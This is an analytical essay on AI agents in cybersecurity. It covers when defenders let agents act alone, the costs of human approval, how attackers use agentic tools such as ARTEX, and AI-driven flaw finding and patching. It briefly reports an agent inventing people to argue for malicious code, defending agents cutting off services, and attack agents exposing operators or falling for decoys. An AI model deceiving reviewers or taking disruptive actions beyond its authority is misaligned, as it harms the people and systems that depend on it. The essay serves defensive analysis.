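Blocking an internet address can do more damage than isolating a laptop, even though it looks gentler. Many unrelated websites may share one address, so blocking a criminal's page could also block a supplier's ordering system. The employees affected may blame the supplier and not tell the security team. If the mistaken block costs $3,000 an hour, the loss is $500 if someone removes it after ten minutes, but $36,000 if nobody notices for 12 hours. Making each block expire automatically limits this loss, though it also lets a real attacker back in.

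The administrator's account shows why reversibility isn't enough by itself. Zeltser groups disabling an account with changes that an AI can undo on its own, which is reasonable for most accounts. But an administrator may be the person who would have corrected the agent's mistake, and important programs may run under the same account. An agent that disabled every administrator's account could leave nobody able to reverse its decision. Zeltser therefore also requires approval for actions with wide effects, however confident the AI is.

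Changing a firewall in front of a hospital or factory scores badly on almost every criterion for letting an AI act alone. These sites often have old equipment whose network connections nobody has fully documented. Restoring a firewall rule takes minutes, but it doesn't undo a delayed operation or save a spoiled batch. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout warns in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments* that a wrong defensive action in industrial or medical systems can be as disruptive as the attack itself. An agent can still draft the change and list what it might affect.

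All five criteria help to estimate *C*, the harm from acting on a false alert, in the threshold for automatic action. They don't cover *q*, the chance that the alert is real, or *L*, the loss that a correct action prevents. A team that used only this framework, without weighing the harm from waiting, would therefore be too cautious in some emergencies. For example, if an intruder is about to shut down the factory anyway, changing its firewall may be safer than waiting.

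### Proving that a low-risk action is low-risk

A rating can be wrong because the defender doesn't know the network well enough. According to ITPro, Chismon wants research on how to prove with certainty, not just probability, that an action rated low-risk really is. For example, he says AI might analyse traffic logs to show conclusively that an organisation knows every route by which its clients connect, or take a program apart to show exactly which network connections it could ever make.

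Both would show a defender what a firewall change could break. If every client connects through three known routes, closing a fourth cuts nobody off. If a program can contact only two servers, blocking all its other connections is safe, and any attempt to reach a third is good evidence of an intruder.

Logs can't easily provide this certainty, because they record only past activity. Suppose a program sends a tax return over a particular route on one day each year. Ninety days of logs have only about a 25% chance of including that day. A defender who closed the route because nobody had used it for three months could cause a failure long after everyone had forgotten the change. A full year of logs would include the tax return but could still miss a connection that the organisation uses only when its main data centre fails.

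Examining the program itself could reveal connections it has never made. This works well if the addresses are written into the program, but many programs read them from a settings file or receive them from another server while running, so the analysis has to cover those sources too. Mathematicians proved in the 1950s that no method can answer such questions for every program. A cautious analysis can still list everything a particular program might contact, although the list may be too long to be useful.

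An AI that does this work needn't be perfectly reliable if something simpler can check the result. Suppose an agent lists the routes that clients use. An ordinary program can compare every connection in the logs with the list and report any that don't match. The agent does the difficult work of identifying and explaining the routes, and a mistake in its list shows up before anyone changes the firewall. The check covers only past connections, so the problem of the annual tax return remains.

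This is still a research programme, not yet a working method. Martin reports that Chismon considers it an unsolved problem to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough to deploy. In October 2026 the NCSC announced a new AI chapter in its research problem book.

### Whether human approval is worth the wait

Human approval is open to two criticisms. The first is that an attacker may finish before people have properly checked each proposal. Slankamenac complains that requiring a click on every step brings back the delay that automation was meant to remove. The second is that people who approve quickly may be checking nothing. Zeltser warns leaders to expect approvers to trust an AI's proposals too readily.

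The earlier calculation can show when approval helps. Let *d* be the share of the preventable loss that occurs while the agent waits, and *r* the share of wrong proposals that the approver stops. Suppose for simplicity that the approver never rejects a correct proposal and that their time is free. Waiting costs *dqL* on average, and the approver prevents mistakes worth *r*(1 − *q*)*C*. Approval is better than letting the agent act alone when

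*r*(1 − *q*)*C* > *dqL*.

In the earlier example of isolating a laptop, a mistake costs $200, a correct action prevents a loss of $50,000, and 48% of alerts are real after an investigation. Even a perfect approver saves only $104 per proposal on average by blocking mistakes. If an attack does its damage evenly over three hours, the approver has to answer within about 47 seconds, or the delay loses more than the approver saves. For an account that several business programs use, where a mistake costs $20,000 and a correct action prevents a loss of $200,000, the approver has about 19 minutes.

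The agent shouldn't disconnect the login server on its own when only 48% of its proposals are correct, because a wrong disconnection costs $2 million and a correct one prevents a loss of $1 million. If a person must approve the proposal and takes 36 minutes to decide, a fifth of the preventable loss will already have occurred. Disconnecting the server can still be worthwhile if the approver stops at least 63% of wrong proposals, but if the approver stops only half, the defender is worse off than if it had done nothing.

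The complaint about delay is therefore convincing for laptops but weak for the login server. The complaint about formality is most serious for the login server, where the action is worthwhile only because of the approver's check. These results depend on the invented costs and on the assumption that damage is steady. Criminals who encrypt files often do most of their damage at the end of an attack, so a short wait may do little harm early on but allow nearly all of the damage if it comes late.

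The AISI incident offers some evidence that human review can work. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup*, AISI's report credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. The maintainer refused the malicious code even though the agent had invented people to argue for it. But maintainers of public software expect bad code from strangers. An employee who has approved a hundred good proposals from the company's own agent is probably less suspicious of the next one.

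Approvers also need information independent of the agent's summary, because text that misled the agent will probably mislead anyone who sees only that summary. Zeltser recommends showing the approver the exact action and the evidence for it, and having someone else recheck a sample of approvals.

Rechecking a sample of approvals may find few mistakes when the agent is rarely wrong. If an agent makes 20 proposals a day, 1% are wrong and the approver misses half of those, a second person who rechecks a tenth of the approvals will find a missed mistake about once every 100 days. The team would learn how often the approver misses mistakes more quickly by inserting some deliberately wrong proposals, with the actions disabled, and counting how many the approver stops.

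Human approval also requires staff. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. A small organisation may have nobody available to approve actions overnight, so it has to choose between letting the agent act alone and leaving the intruder undisturbed until staff return.

A temporary action can avoid part of this conflict. The agent could disable an account for 20 minutes and ask a person whether to extend the block. If the person says no or doesn't answer, the block ends. A mistaken block then disrupts work for 20 minutes, while a correct one delays the intruder as someone reads the evidence. A temporary block wouldn't be safe for a system that can't stop even briefly, such as one that keeps a patient alive.

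### Who answers for the result

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs recommends in Global Security Mag that organisations agree on classes of low-risk, reversible actions, with a clear owner for each system and a tested way to undo the change. The person who approves such a class in advance answers for the limits, the list of protected systems and the decision to trust the agent within those limits, instead of judging each laptop individually.

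Naming one person can also be unfair. An approver who receives a one-line recommendation at night, with a minute to decide, has little real influence on the outcome. McFarlane argues that liability should depend on who controlled what, which risks people could foresee and whose acts or omissions contributed to the harm. Under this approach, an organisation that gave an agent too much authority and poor supervision would be responsible for negligent deployment, but the company that installed the agent or the model's developer might share the blame. He cites the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who said of the Hugging Face incident that responsibility lies with the people and organisations that deploy such systems. These are arguments about what the rules should be, and courts may divide the blame differently.

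Good records make it possible to divide responsibility this way. Suppose an agent disables an account and payroll fails as a result. Much of the fault is the manager's if the manager set the agent's limits without asking what depended on the account. The supplier may be partly responsible if it replaced the model the week before without telling anyone. Zeltser therefore suggests asking whether a security product notifies users when its AI model changes.

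Responsibility for an agent also includes withdrawing authority it should no longer have. Zeltser recommends that every grant of autonomy expire on a set date, after which the agent needs approval for each action until the responsible person renews the grant. A team should also reconsider the grant after a warning sign, such as having to undo two of the agent's actions in a quarter.

The right number depends on how often the agent acts and how much harm a mistake could do. If an agent isolates 20 laptops a day, two reversals in a quarter mean an error rate of about 0.1%, which is excellent. Slankamenac thinks leaders might accept mistakes in 1 or 2% of an agent's immediate actions, which would be 18 to 36 mistakes in the same quarter. Even one mistake could be too many for an agent that changes firewalls that protect hospitals.

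## Do attackers also need control and predictability?

An attacker who delegates work to an AI agent also takes risks, since the agent may set off an alarm, break into the wrong company or leave evidence that leads back to the attacker. The fifth premise, the most disputed of the five, is that despite these risks attackers largely lack a defender's need for evaluation, predictability and control.

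### Deception and detection

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, an essay summarising his article in *International Security*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI's weaknesses hurt attackers more than defenders. He says an attacker has to deceive, by getting into a system and making it do what they want without anyone noticing, while a defender has to detect this. AI models are very good at recognising patterns in large amounts of data, which suits detection. But they tend to repeat patterns from their training, so an attacking agent uses well-known tools that a well-equipped defender already recognises. Models also make things up and act unpredictably, which adds risk to an already risky operation.

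Maschmeyer separates efficiency from effectiveness. AI lets attackers do more, faster and with fewer people, but he sees little evidence that it makes them more likely to reach a particular goal unnoticed. This is a problem for a state that wants one ministry's files, but not for a thief who will take anything. Important targets are usually better defended, so attacking them takes more cunning and failure has worse consequences. They also tend to have large networks, which give a detection system more data. AI should therefore favour the defender more as the stakes rise.

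If he is right, the fifth premise is false for the most capable attackers but still holds for the least capable, because he expects AI to help criminals a great deal against small organisations with weak security.

Maschmeyer tests the theory on three cases. In June 2025 an AI system called XBOW topped the rankings on HackerOne, a site where people report software flaws. It had reported nearly 1,000 flaws, but a researcher who reviewed them found that many were basic. In early 2026 a small group used Claude and ChatGPT to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. The group had to write more than 1,000 prompts, and a month earlier another group had stolen over 15 times as much data without such help. The third case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, which failed against most of its targets.

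These cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for what AI can't do. Agents have since found their own route through Zero Energy, where nobody had planted one, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models only repeat what they have seen. Irregular's tests support Maschmeyer's view more, because GPT-6 Astra was much worse at evasion than at attacking networks.

"Deception" also covers two skills, deceiving people and hiding from monitoring software. AI is already good at deceiving people. Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions Microsoft's responders investigated in the year to June 2026, up from 7% a year earlier. Microsoft adds that AI can fix the forged documents, clumsy writing, foreign accents and missing online histories that used to give fraudsters away. The evidence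 on hiding from monitoring software supports Maschmeyer.

The claim that AI excels at detection needs a qualification too. On ALERT-BENCH, only a carefully redesigned system caught nearly all the attack alerts.

### Speed, intensity and control

In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer argues that sponsors of cyber operations face a trade-off between speed, intensity (the size of the effect) and control over what happens. The more they gain of one, the more they tend to lose of the others. For example, spies who hurry have less time to learn how the target's network works, and malware that damages more machines is harder to confine to the intended ones.

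On this view, an attacker who uses an AI agent to move faster gives up some control. An agent told to steal particular data from one organisation might attack that organisation's cloud provider instead, or fail to find the data and produce something that looks like it. A person could check each step, but the attack would then go only as fast as that person. Defenders face the same trade-off between speed and control when they require human approval.

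The invented data is also a problem for the second premise, that attackers can tell from the attack itself whether the AI worked. Attackers can test a stolen password by trying it, but an intelligence agency can't so easily check a plausible summary of a minister's plans. The agency could reduce the risk of invented data by using the AI only to find the files and an ordinary program to copy them.

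However, Maschmeyer also warns that attackers who expect defensive AI to learn their methods may put all their resources into one enormous attack while those methods still work. They would then have very little control over the result.

### When one mistake ends the campaign

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assumes that a failure costs the attacker nothing except the price of another try. Suppose instead that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, exposes the attacker and ends the campaign with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing, so that the attacker can try again. Let *S* be the chance of eventual success. The attacker either succeeds now or, with probability 1 − *p* − *d*, is back where they started, so

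*S* = *p* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*S*, which gives *S* = *p* / (*p* + *d*).

If *p* is 5% and *d* is 10%, the chance of success stays below one third, however many attempts the attacker makes. The first ten attempts give a 27% chance, and all later attempts together add less than seven percentage points. Without the risk of exposure, 60 attempts would give a 95% chance.

Only the ratio of *p* to *d* matters here. Doubling *p* or halving *d* raises the chance of success from a third to a half, but a new model that doubles both is no improvement. An attacker who wants a 90% chance needs *p* to be nine times *d*, so with *p* at 5%, the risk of exposure has to stay below about 0.6% per attempt. An attacker with a single target therefore has good reason to want an agent they can control and predict.

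An attacker with many targets has much less need for control and predictability. If detection shuts them out of only the network that raised the alarm, they can move to the next one. With an independent one-third chance of getting into each of ten networks, they have a 98% chance of getting into at least one.

The formula also assumes that exposure ends the campaign at once. In practice, defenders take time to respond, so an agent that is detected early can still get in if it makes enough attempts before they act. For example, an agent might set off an alarm with its first action and then make 20 attempts an hour, each with a 5% chance of success. If the defenders take three hours to respond, the agent gets 60 attempts and has a 95% chance of getting in. If they respond in 15 minutes, it gets five attempts and a 23% chance.

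### What else can expose an attacker

An attacker who uses a company's AI model gives that company a record of the attack, as happened in the campaign against 30 organisations. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, argues that defenders can more easily use the most capable models because attackers have to protect their operational security (*International AI Safety Report*, 2026, NCC Group's comment on the report of that name).

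Attackers can get around this by running an open model on their own machines or by stealing access to other people's accounts. Help Net Security reports that open models are only seven months behind closed ones at coordinating attacks. Its article *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes thieves who ran up charges of as much as $1 million on victims' accounts, and a black market that resells such access. Operational security does hold attackers back somewhat, but a seven-month delay is modest.

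An agent can also expose its operator by accident. In one campaign, an attacker sent instructions over Telegram to an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent started a web server in its working folder, which published the attacker's passwords for AI services, target lists, attack code and command history. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat intelligence team, read all of it.

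The agent's attacks had also failed, so it did this attacker more harm than good. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), none of the autonomous attacks succeeded, while three manual ones did. The Hacker News notes that Unit 42 also mentions 11 other systems on which the attacker ran commands, and doesn't reconcile the two counts.

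Other attackers were just as careless but much more successful. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike found four attackers who had left their agent software in folders open to anyone on the internet. One had broken into at least 15 medical institutions in Argentina and taken patient records. Another knew little about security and relied on 819 ready-made sets of instructions from a public collection, yet got into government systems. Exposure evidently came too late to prevent these break-ins, so it doesn't count towards *d* in the formula, which includes only exposure that stops the attack.

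Arrest would stop an attacker more thoroughly. Krell argues in Global Security Mag that attackers can't give an agent broad access and walk away, because it might scan the wrong target, contact a victim or create evidence against them. In the earlier example, a failed attempt cost $168 and a success brought in $100,000, so an attempt was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 0.17%. Suppose that each failure also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of an arrest that the attacker would pay $5 million to avoid. That adds an expected $500 to the cost of each failure and raises the threshold to 0.66%. The chance of arrest would have to rise to about 2% per failure before the attacker became as cautious as a defender who needs even odds to act.

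Criminals who work from a country that won't prosecute or extradite them face much lower odds than that. Maschmeyer notes that small groups typically choose foreign victims for this reason. Criminal liability therefore seriously constrains attackers who live within reach of the victim's police, but has little effect on many others.

### How noticeable agent-run attacks are

Much of the recent activity involves ARTEX, a program that uses several AI agents to plan and carry out an attack together. A developer released it for free in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers soon began using it. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November, advises on defending against ARTEX and similar tools. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports the agency's view that such tools "trade stealth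 for speed". They are easier to detect because they generate heavy traffic and interact with almost everything they find.

Microsoft came to a similar conclusion about ARTEX. ARTEX's agents send bursts of varied requests, retry quickly and move from one stage of an attack to the next faster than a person could. By default, they don't disguise this behaviour. An operator can change the traffic's internet address, but the pattern of behaviour is harder to hide. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks, also describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

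These agents also fall for decoys. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖* reports that Microsoft found decoys reduced the attack traffic and detected it accurately. The NCSC recommends decoys partly because they use up an agent's time and limited number of attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that in October and early November, some ARTEX agents sent requests containing the attackers' own campaign records to Amazon decoys that imitate AI services.

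This evidence supports Maschmeyer, with two reservations. First, security companies can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed, so a quiet agent wouldn't appear in their reports. Second, the noise may come more from the tools than from the models. ARTEX was written for people who test networks with the owner's permission, and they have little reason to hide. The NCSC warns that future tools may be built for stealth. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reported that Google had seen the same noisy behaviour but expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months.

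State attackers have adopted the noisy tools anyway, which is a bigger problem for Maschmeyer's theory. Microsoft names several Chinese and North Korean groups that use ARTEX, including Salt Typhoon, which is known for spying on telephone companies. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports break-ins with a similar tool called Cairn. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* adds that unidentified attackers, who apparently used ARTEX, stole data from three American intelligence agencies, including the CIA. These are the high-stakes targets against which Maschmeyer expects AI to help least.

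The best-documented case involves Storm-0940, a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state. In October 2026 it used ARTEX to try to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports more than 151,000 failed logins and no successful ones. Account lockouts blocked almost 98% of the attempts.

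The group did far better with login credentials stolen from ConnectWise, whose software manages other companies' computer systems. The attackers used them to try to enter the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 organisations. The security company Huntress found sign-in activity at almost 1,000 of these, and the attackers had got into more than 300 of them. In some attacks, they gained administrator-level access in under three hours.

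These logins were also conspicuous, with more than 200 coming from the same range of addresses in under four minutes. According to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, public reports of the break-in appeared on 15 October, five days after the password guessing began. Microsoft says most of the targeting failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations.

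Storm-0940's attack was so noisy that it lost its secrecy within days, but by then the group had already got in. It is unclear how much the AI agents contributed, because Huntress thought the logins looked like a script working through a list, and nobody has explained how the group stole the credentials. Still, the case shows that a state-backed group can find a conspicuous attack worthwhile.

### Four kinds of attacker

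Whether attackers need control depends on what they want. The table compares four kinds of attacker by how many mistakes each can tolerate and what each needs from an AI agent.

| Attacker | Error tolerance | Evaluation | Predictability | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate criminals | Very high, because there is always another target | Little: they can count what they have stolen | Little: variety may find more openings | Enough to hide their own identity and servers |
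| Targeted extortionists | High during the break-in, lower afterwards | Some: if they sell decryption, it has to work | Some, mainly once they start to encrypt files | Some: the victim must still be able to pay |
| Spies | Low if they want to stay hidden for years | A lot: they need to know what the victim's security software detects | A lot: one odd action can reveal them | A lot: the agent must stay quiet and on target |
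| Saboteurs | High if any damage will do, very low if only one target may suffer | Little for crude damage, a lot for a precise effect | Little for crude damage, a lot for a precise effect | Little if they don't mind who else suffers, otherwise a lot |

Extortionists who target a specific victim can tolerate a noisy break-in if it is over quickly. In a case Unit 42 investigated, an attacker's agents did in under ten hours what would normally take people about two weeks. @IT's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌* says that the agents left plenty of evidence, including an 80-page audit of the victim's security. The victim's controls also blocked one attempt to plant a back door. The attacker still got as far as negotiating with the victim.

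Extortionists who encrypt files have to be more careful not to damage them, because victims stop paying if they learn that paying won't bring their data back. The operators of WannaCry, malware that encrypted more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. Security experts advised against paying, and the operators collected only about $140,000, or less than a dollar per computer. An AI agent that corrupted files during encryption would hurt a criminal's income in a similar way. Extortionists who only threaten to publish stolen data avoid this problem because they don't have to restore anything.

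Among attackers, spies come closest to needing the control and predictability that defenders need. An intruder who has read a ministry's email for three years loses all future access if an AI agent is detected trying to enter one wrong system. Yet some spies begin by collecting entry points at hundreds of organisations, as Storm-0940 did, and can tolerate losing most of them. A spy agency can let easily detected agents do that early work from rented servers, then have experienced people take over inside the few networks it most wants. It would be choosing which tasks to automate by how much harm a mistake would do, as Chismon advises defenders to do.

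NotPetya shows why saboteurs are hard to classify. In June 2017, this malware entered Ukrainian companies through an accounting software update, then spread between computers on its own. It crippled companies far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping firm Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. The American and British governments blamed Russian military intelligence, yet the malware also reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion.

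Either the attackers meant to hurt only Ukraine and lost control of their weapon, or they didn't care who else suffered and so didn't need control. The United States later charged six Russian officers over this and other attacks, but the officers were in Russia, so the charges did little to penalize carelessness.

The makers of Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, wanted to break particular machines without revealing the cause, so they designed it to check that it had reached the right equipment before acting. Even so, it spread to computers outside the plant, which led to its discovery in 2010. A saboteur with such a narrow aim would have good reason to distrust an AI agent that might pick its own target.

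### Attackers who don't care what they break

The best reply to Maschmeyer is that attackers and defenders want control over different things. An attacker wants to avoid exposure and perhaps to hit the right target, while a defender also has to keep the network running. If an attacker's agent crashes a hospital's appointment system while looking for passwords, the crash harms the hospital, but it harms the attacker only if it alerts the security team.

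The attacks reported in Britain since September left some services unavailable, according to the Brazilian newspaper O Liberal. An attacker who only wanted access had no reason to care about that, but defenders who copied these methods would have to deal with the damage themselves. In ITPro, Chismon advises defenders not to mimic attackers' use of agents because they would risk breaking things.

Attackers who do need control can often get it more easily than defenders. They can practise in private against the security products their victims use, as the Russian operation that kept rebuilding its malware did. They can choose when to start, and stop if something looks wrong. A criminal needs nobody's approval. A state agency may need permission from lawyers and ministers, so it may face some of the same delays as defenders, but it doesn't need the victim's employees to agree.

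The fifth premise therefore holds well for indiscriminate criminals and for saboteurs who will accept any damage. It also holds for extortionists during the break-in and for spies while they are gathering expendable entry points. It fails for a spy who must stay hidden in one network and for a saboteur who must damage one target and no other. A local council or a small manufacturer mostly faces attackers who can tolerate a clumsy AI agent. A foreign ministry also faces some who can't, but it can't assume that they will avoid using AI.

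Maschmeyer himself expects attackers to benefit first, by exploiting those who are slow to adopt AI, and defenders to gain the advantage in the long term. He blames the slow adoption on bureaucracy and costly compliance procedures, whereas Chismon thinks much of the checking is necessary to avoid breaking things. They disagree about how much of the delay defenders could safely remove, but agree that attackers gain from it in the meantime.

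## Finding and fixing flaws before an attack

Much of the checking is unnecessary when nobody is using the system yet. A company that attacks its own software before release can let an AI agent crash a test copy a thousand times without affecting customers. Like an attacker, the company can also tell clearly when an attack has worked. An agent that finds a way in on only 5% of its attempts is therefore about as useful to the defender as to an attacker. If the five premises are right, the gap between attack and defence should be narrowest here.

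NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, advises organisations that use AI to search for flaws to limit what the AI can do and access. Without those limits, it might leak information or disrupt their systems.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Someone has to find a flaw, confirm it, and then write, test, release and install a fix. An attacker can still use the flaw until the fix is installed.

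| Stage | How to check the AI's work | What a mistake usually costs |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Try to confirm the flaw | Wasted expert time, or a flaw that stays in the software |
| Confirm | Run an exploit on a test copy | Another attempt, or a real flaw dismissed |
| Write a fix | Run the same exploit again | Another attempt |
| Test the fix | Try variations of the attack and everything users normally do | A faulty fix goes out to users |
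| Release | Give the fix to a few users first | Many users receive the same fault |
| Install | Watch the live system | A service stops, or the flaw stays open |

Confirming a flaw is easiest when exploiting it makes the program crash. Older tools called fuzzers rely on this, feeding a program malformed input until it crashes. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes how NOVA, an AI system built by Unit 42, reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects over two months. Only 8% were of the kinds that fuzzers are good at finding. Many of the others were permission faults, such as when a program checks who a user is but not whether that user may open a particular file. Exploiting such a fault doesn't crash the program, so the tester has to know what the program was supposed to allow.

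NOVA could still confirm many flaws by exploiting them. In 2,776 of the 4,141 cases where an application relied on a flawed component, NOVA triggered the flaw from within the application. Unit 42 says NOVA's own checks confirmed all 14,090 flaws, but outsiders can't verify this because Unit 42 hasn't named any of the affected projects. When AISI used AI agents to look for mistakes in the settings of its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive results.

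Testing a fix again requires full evaluation. Rerunning the old exploit shows whether that attack still works, but not whether a slightly different attack would fail or whether everything else still works. Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in a website by entering unusual characters in a form. An agent could block the exploit by rejecting every character outside the English alphabet, but then a customer called José couldn't enter his name.

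Finding more flaws makes this problem worse. If each fix has a 5% chance of breaking something and tests catch 90% of those faults, a single fix has a 0.5% chance of causing a fault that the tests miss. A release with 100 fixes has a 39% chance of containing at least one such fault.

The first premise also applies to installation, because a mistake now affects people who are using the system. Guo and colleagues note that a fix may also conflict with other software that depends on the program. The supplier can't test every combination its customers use, so careful customers test the fix again themselves. A faulty update sent to everyone at once can cause a widespread outage, as CrowdStrike's did.

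### Agents that attacked and defended identical machines

*Cybersecurity AI* measured how much harder defence becomes when the repaired machine has to keep working. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. The defending agent started with an administrator's login, while the attacking agent started with only the other machine's address. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, and had 15 minutes.

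The table gives the results for the 46 teams. Attackers had to prove their progress by capturing a file that only an ordinary user of the machine could read, and then one that only its administrator could read.

| Measure of success | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: get into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attack: capture the user's file | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attack: capture the administrator's file | 1 | 2.2% |
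| Defence: fix at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: fix a flaw and keep every service running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: fix a flaw, keep every service running and keep the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders fixed flaws significantly more often than the attackers got in. If successful defence also requires keeping the services running, the defenders' success rate falls by more than half and the difference is no longer significant. The defending agents often cut off services by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Services also failed in two matches in which neither team fixed anything, so bad fixes weren't the only cause.

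The researchers say these results challenge the claim that AI favours attackers, but they also support the argument from reliability, since the defenders lost their lead only when they had to keep the machine working. Before release, the easier measure, which doesn't require this, is closer to the right one, because an agent that breaks a test copy can restore it and try again without cutting off users, as it would on a live machine.

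When defenders had to keep services running, the results were compatible with anything from a 22-point lead for attackers to a 14-point lead for defenders, so the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean the two sides were equal.

Whether attackers or defenders did better depends on which reasonable definition of success we use. Under the strictest measure of defence, a team fails if it kept the opponent out without fixing anything. If keeping the opponent out is enough, defenders succeeded on 33 of the 46 machines (72%), though often because the attacker was incompetent. The main measure of attack is lenient because it counts any access as success. Attackers captured the user's file about as often as defenders succeeded on the strictest measure.

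People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and a 15-minute match leaves little time for a long attack or a careful repair. The two lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. The newest models might do much better at both attack and repair, so the contest is better evidence that the definition matters than that either side is ahead now.

### Flaws found and fixes installed

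DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. Seven teams entered AI systems that searched open-source software for flaws the organisers had planted, then tried to fix them. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied fixes for 11. Guo and colleagues mention that AI had fixed a real error in SQLite3, a widely used database program, earlier in the competition.

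The final showed that AI could find flaws and write fixes for them. The organisers could check a fix automatically, and no business depended on the repaired copy. More recent projects have had to persuade the software's maintainers to accept their fixes, which takes longer.

Trail of Bits, a security company that came second in DARPA's final, publishes a running list, *Issues found*, of potential bugs from its AI-assisted work on 70 open-source codebases. By late August 2026, the list had 2,036 entries. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466 of them, or 23%, though a fix protects only the people who install it. Fixes for another 213 were waiting, and the other 1,357 had no fix listed. Some of those 1,357 may not have been real flaws, because the total includes reports that somebody later dismissed.

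The British government's figures are harder to interpret. Its first trial produced the 407 findings described earlier, and a second involved more departments. In October the government said the two trials had helped to "identify and fix over a thousand potential cyber vulnerabilities", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* repeats the claim but omits the word "potential".

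CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports a more careful statement from December by a government spokesperson, who said that the programme, Project Dromos, had found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities in 18 departments and that the departments had fixed all the *critical* ones. Moise (2026), in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate cu ajutorul AI*, gives the exact total as 1,352, in 548 code repositories, and says the pilots helped to fix every flaw.

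There is little evidence for the larger claim, though it may be true. The UK Government case study of the first trial says that departments patched the critical and high-risk issues they judged exploitable, and that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Leaving the others unpatched may have been sensible, because fixing a minor flaw could be riskier than leaving it alone if another protection already blocks it.

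An outside researcher, Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the company ControlPlane, found more flaws in the government's public code. He used Claude models on a laptop to examine 349 codebases from 33 public bodies, and about two-thirds had flaws. ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases* reports that the worst case was at the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England. It had left a login credential on a public website for 18 months, and anyone who found the credential could read and change files across the organisation.

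The Inspectorate says it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of the report. An organisation can cancel a leaked credential without changing any software, so nearly all of the delay came from not knowing about the leak. AI is very useful for problems like this, but it helps less when a fix has to pass through several suppliers and then each customer's tests.

### Why a published fix can help attackers

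Installing a fix often takes far longer than finding the flaw. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems, and Help Net Security reports Unit 42's estimate of an average of 55 days across industries. Attackers can exploit the flaw throughout this delay. The fix also helps them, because they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see which lines changed. Working out an exploit from a few changed lines takes much less effort than finding the flaw from scratch.

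Suppose an organisation's suppliers release one security fix a day, and attackers need five days to turn each fix into an exploit. If the organisation takes 55 days to install a fix, each flaw is exposed for 50 days, so about 50 flaws are exposed at any time. That number rises to about 466 if installation takes 471 days, and falls to three if it takes eight. In practice attackers ignore most flaws, so the real numbers would be lower. But if AI doubles the number of fixes and nobody installs them faster, the number of exposed flaws doubles too.

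Organisations can sometimes greatly shorten the delay. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that a central monitoring service had helped cut the time taken to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He didn't say how severe the weaknesses were or how much testing the fixes needed, so other organisations may not match this.

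Guo and colleagues expect AI to help install fixes faster by writing tests, correcting settings and finding conflicts between programs, but when they wrote in 2025, they knew of no research on using AI for this. An agent that installs fixes has to change live systems, so it needs the same limits and approvals as an agent that disconnects computers.

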